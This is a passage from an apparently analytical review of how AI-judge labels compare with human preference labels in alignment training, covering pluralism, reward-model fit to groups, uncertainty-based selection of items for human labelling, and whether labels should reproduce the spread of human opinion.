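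There is little direct evidence of how the missing spread affects trained models. The closest experiments either vary how developers combine human ratings or examine finished reward models. They don't train matched models on human and AI labels and then compare the models' diversity or how well they satisfy different groups.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant training experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. The raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses. They then trained seven models with DPO, combining the toxicity ratings in five ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each response, 0.158 when they took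 a majority vote, 0.146 when they used one rater's score, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings.

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples, and requiring unanimity discards most of the data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give about one label per response. Averaging still reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting, which supports the view that disagreement contains useful information. However, the experiment measured toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show that any of the models came closer to the spread of human opinion.

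The results also depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by 5.0 points. These effects are modest, but they show that a model can learn the standards of the group whose ratings it is trained on, and it could presumably learn a judge's standards in the same way.

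Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven public reward models score each possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into a distribution. On questions from PRISM, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of demographic groups by fit was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Naming a group in the prompt did not remove the differences in fit.

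The group ranking should be read with the same caution as the early rankings of language models. People with incomes under $30,000 were among the best matched, but they also tend to give the most evenly spread answers. The overall match also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the answers unchanged but makes the distribution more concentrated. Yang argues that reward models that rank answers in the same order would produce the same trained model, but under the usual penalty the size of the gaps between rewards also affects the result.

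Some of the spread of opinion disappears before anyone labels a pair of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that existing datasets make it hard for training methods to learn varied preferences because the candidate responses are too alike. If both responses to the question about banning cars support a ban, even a perfectly representative panel can't record that 40% of people would prefer a different answer. Prompting for contrasting responses considerably widened the range of values they covered.

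### Which items to send to people

Since human labels are expensive, a developer may want to buy them only where they would improve on the judge's predictions. One rule is to send people the pairs on which the judge's predicted shares are closest to even. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) argues that this rule fails to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement among people, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the judge's lack of information about how people divide. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

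The method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. If that number, called trust, is λ, the judge predicts shares q, and n people have already given the counts c, the estimate is

(λq + c) / (λ + n).

Suppose a judge predicts a 90/10 split and its trust is 5, meaning that its prediction counts as much as five human labels. If five people have split 2 to 3, the combined estimate is (4.5 + 2)/10, or 65/35. A regression on labels already collected sets the trust for each item, using features such as the item's similarity to others that people have labeled.

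The total, λ + n, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. An item on which 50 people have split 25 to 25 has the same predicted shares as an item with no human labels for which the judge predicts 50/50. Another label would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a lot. Lail ranks items by the expected information one more label would give about the true shares.

The first test used 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted the results of 100 rolls from descriptions that ranged from uninformative to precise. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the rolls were split among the three sides. The judge's stated confidence was useless for predicting its error. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description was uninformative and 15 when the description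 was precise and the predictions were almost perfect.

The second test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. Each rule ranked the items, and the top tenth of each ranking received human labels. The table shows the total error those labels removed, where error is the sum of absolute differences from the human shares.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
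| Fewest human labels so far | 14.3 |
| Expected reduction in squared error (the planned main test) | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Most evenly spread prediction | 8.2 |

Ranking items by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing the items that looked most divided, which did no better than chance. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by epistemic uncertainty, and the planned main rule's advantage over the most-divided rule was not statistically clear. The regression had assigned nearly every item the same level of trust, equivalent to about five labels, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts, which Lail had varied on purpose. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can identify which items a judge is reliable on. It also used only one judge and one prompt design, and it used sentence pairs instead of chatbot responses.

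Lail advises sending human annotators the items the judge is ignorant about, not the ones that are truly contested. This is right if the aim is to estimate what share of people prefer each response, because a soft label is more useful than another annotation when a pair is already known to split people evenly. But if the developer has to decide how the chatbot should behave on such pairs, people should still see them so they can discuss a policy, since another vote can't settle that.

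Measuring the split on every contested pair would take many human labels, because estimating a 60/40 share with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 96 labels per pair. Correcting the judge over a whole batch takes fewer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as biased observations of human preferences and combines many of them with a few human labels. Its method gave better results than simply mixing AI and human labels.

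In the simplest correction of this sort, the developer would draw 200 pairs at random from the batch of borderline requests and have one person label each. If people preferred compliance in 60% of the pairs and the judge's labels averaged 95%, the developer would lower the judge's figure by 35 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. This corrects the average for the batch but can't identify the pairs on which people are more or less divided than 60/40.

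### Whether labels should copy opinion

A judge that reproduces the spread of human opinion also reproduces human mistakes. Suppose 30% of people prefer a response which says that antibiotics cure colds. A label that preserves this 70/30 split produces a reward gap of 0.85. With β = 0.5, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will give the false one about 16% of the time afterward. A judge that confidently rejects the false answer is more useful here, even though it represents human opinion less accurately.

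Research on human feedback gives this objection some support. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which people favored responses that agreed with their own stance and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced models gave more weight to correctness and harmlessness. Human raters also overlooked factual errors and favored assertive responses. In such cases, a judge's departure from human opinion may be an improvement.

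Prejudice raises a similar problem, though the question is no longer purely factual. If a fifth of a population holds a racist view, few developers would want a chatbot to express it in a fifth of its replies. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that matched human opinion perfectly might also replicate human biases. They offer their measure for detecting misrepresentation and advise against blindly optimizing models to score well on it.

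A single verdict also helps when people need to know in advance what a chatbot will do. Users can read and criticize a published rule about dangerous requests, and a judge can apply it the same way every time. If a chatbot randomly complied with or refused the same request, it would treat users unfairly, and they could easily get around a refusal by asking again. Xu and colleagues point out that a court has to issue one binding ruling even when its members disagree, though it can record the dissent in its reasoning.

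The case for preserving spread is strongest on questions that no fact or accepted rule can settle, such as how to weigh free expression against offense. Santurkar and colleagues note that every response to a subjective question, even a refusal, encodes an opinion. If people split 60/40 and the judge always chooses the majority side, the developer has excluded the minority's view, possibly without knowing it existed. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites Varshney's argument that this presents developers' particular values as universal and imposes them on a global public.

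Hard labels can also make a contested judgment look like a fact. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive speech, and found that training on majority votes made models overconfident on the posts where confidence was least justified. The paper suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that reward models may have the same problem. It used one dataset with three annotators per post, too few to tell whether annotators disagreed because their values differed or because some misread the post.

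Much of the conflict between the two positions comes from using a label both as a measurement of opinion and as a target for behavior. A developer can record that 20% of people hold a prejudiced view without training a chatbot to express it, or that people split 60/40 on a moral question without training one to take each side in those proportions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three forms of pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, adopts a particular perspective when asked, or matches the distribution of views in a population.

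Only the third requires replies in the same proportions as human opinion, and it suits simulated surveys better than advice. For the question about banning cars, a reply that presents both sides would serve most users better than one that picks a side at random. For matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, the model can follow each user's wishes. In both cases, developers can use recorded disagreement to see where a single style or stance would fail many people.

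People can also contribute to the rules that a judge applies. In Collective Constitutional AI, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also describes, the principles come from public deliberation. The judge can then give firm verdicts under those principles. This still produces one answer where people disagree, but the choice is open to inspection. It works less well if the principles are vague, because the judge's own leanings then decide the close cases.

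Many pairs of responses differ in both facts and values. One response about gun control may cite a false statistic while the other is accurate but one-sided, and a preference label doesn't record which fault mattered to the annotator. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that such labels don't separate what people want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. A developer could have a judge check the facts first, correct or discard false responses, and then ask people to compare the remaining ones. That would keep factual errors from affecting the share of people who prefer each response, but someone would still have to decide which claims count as facts, and people disagree about that on some contested questions.
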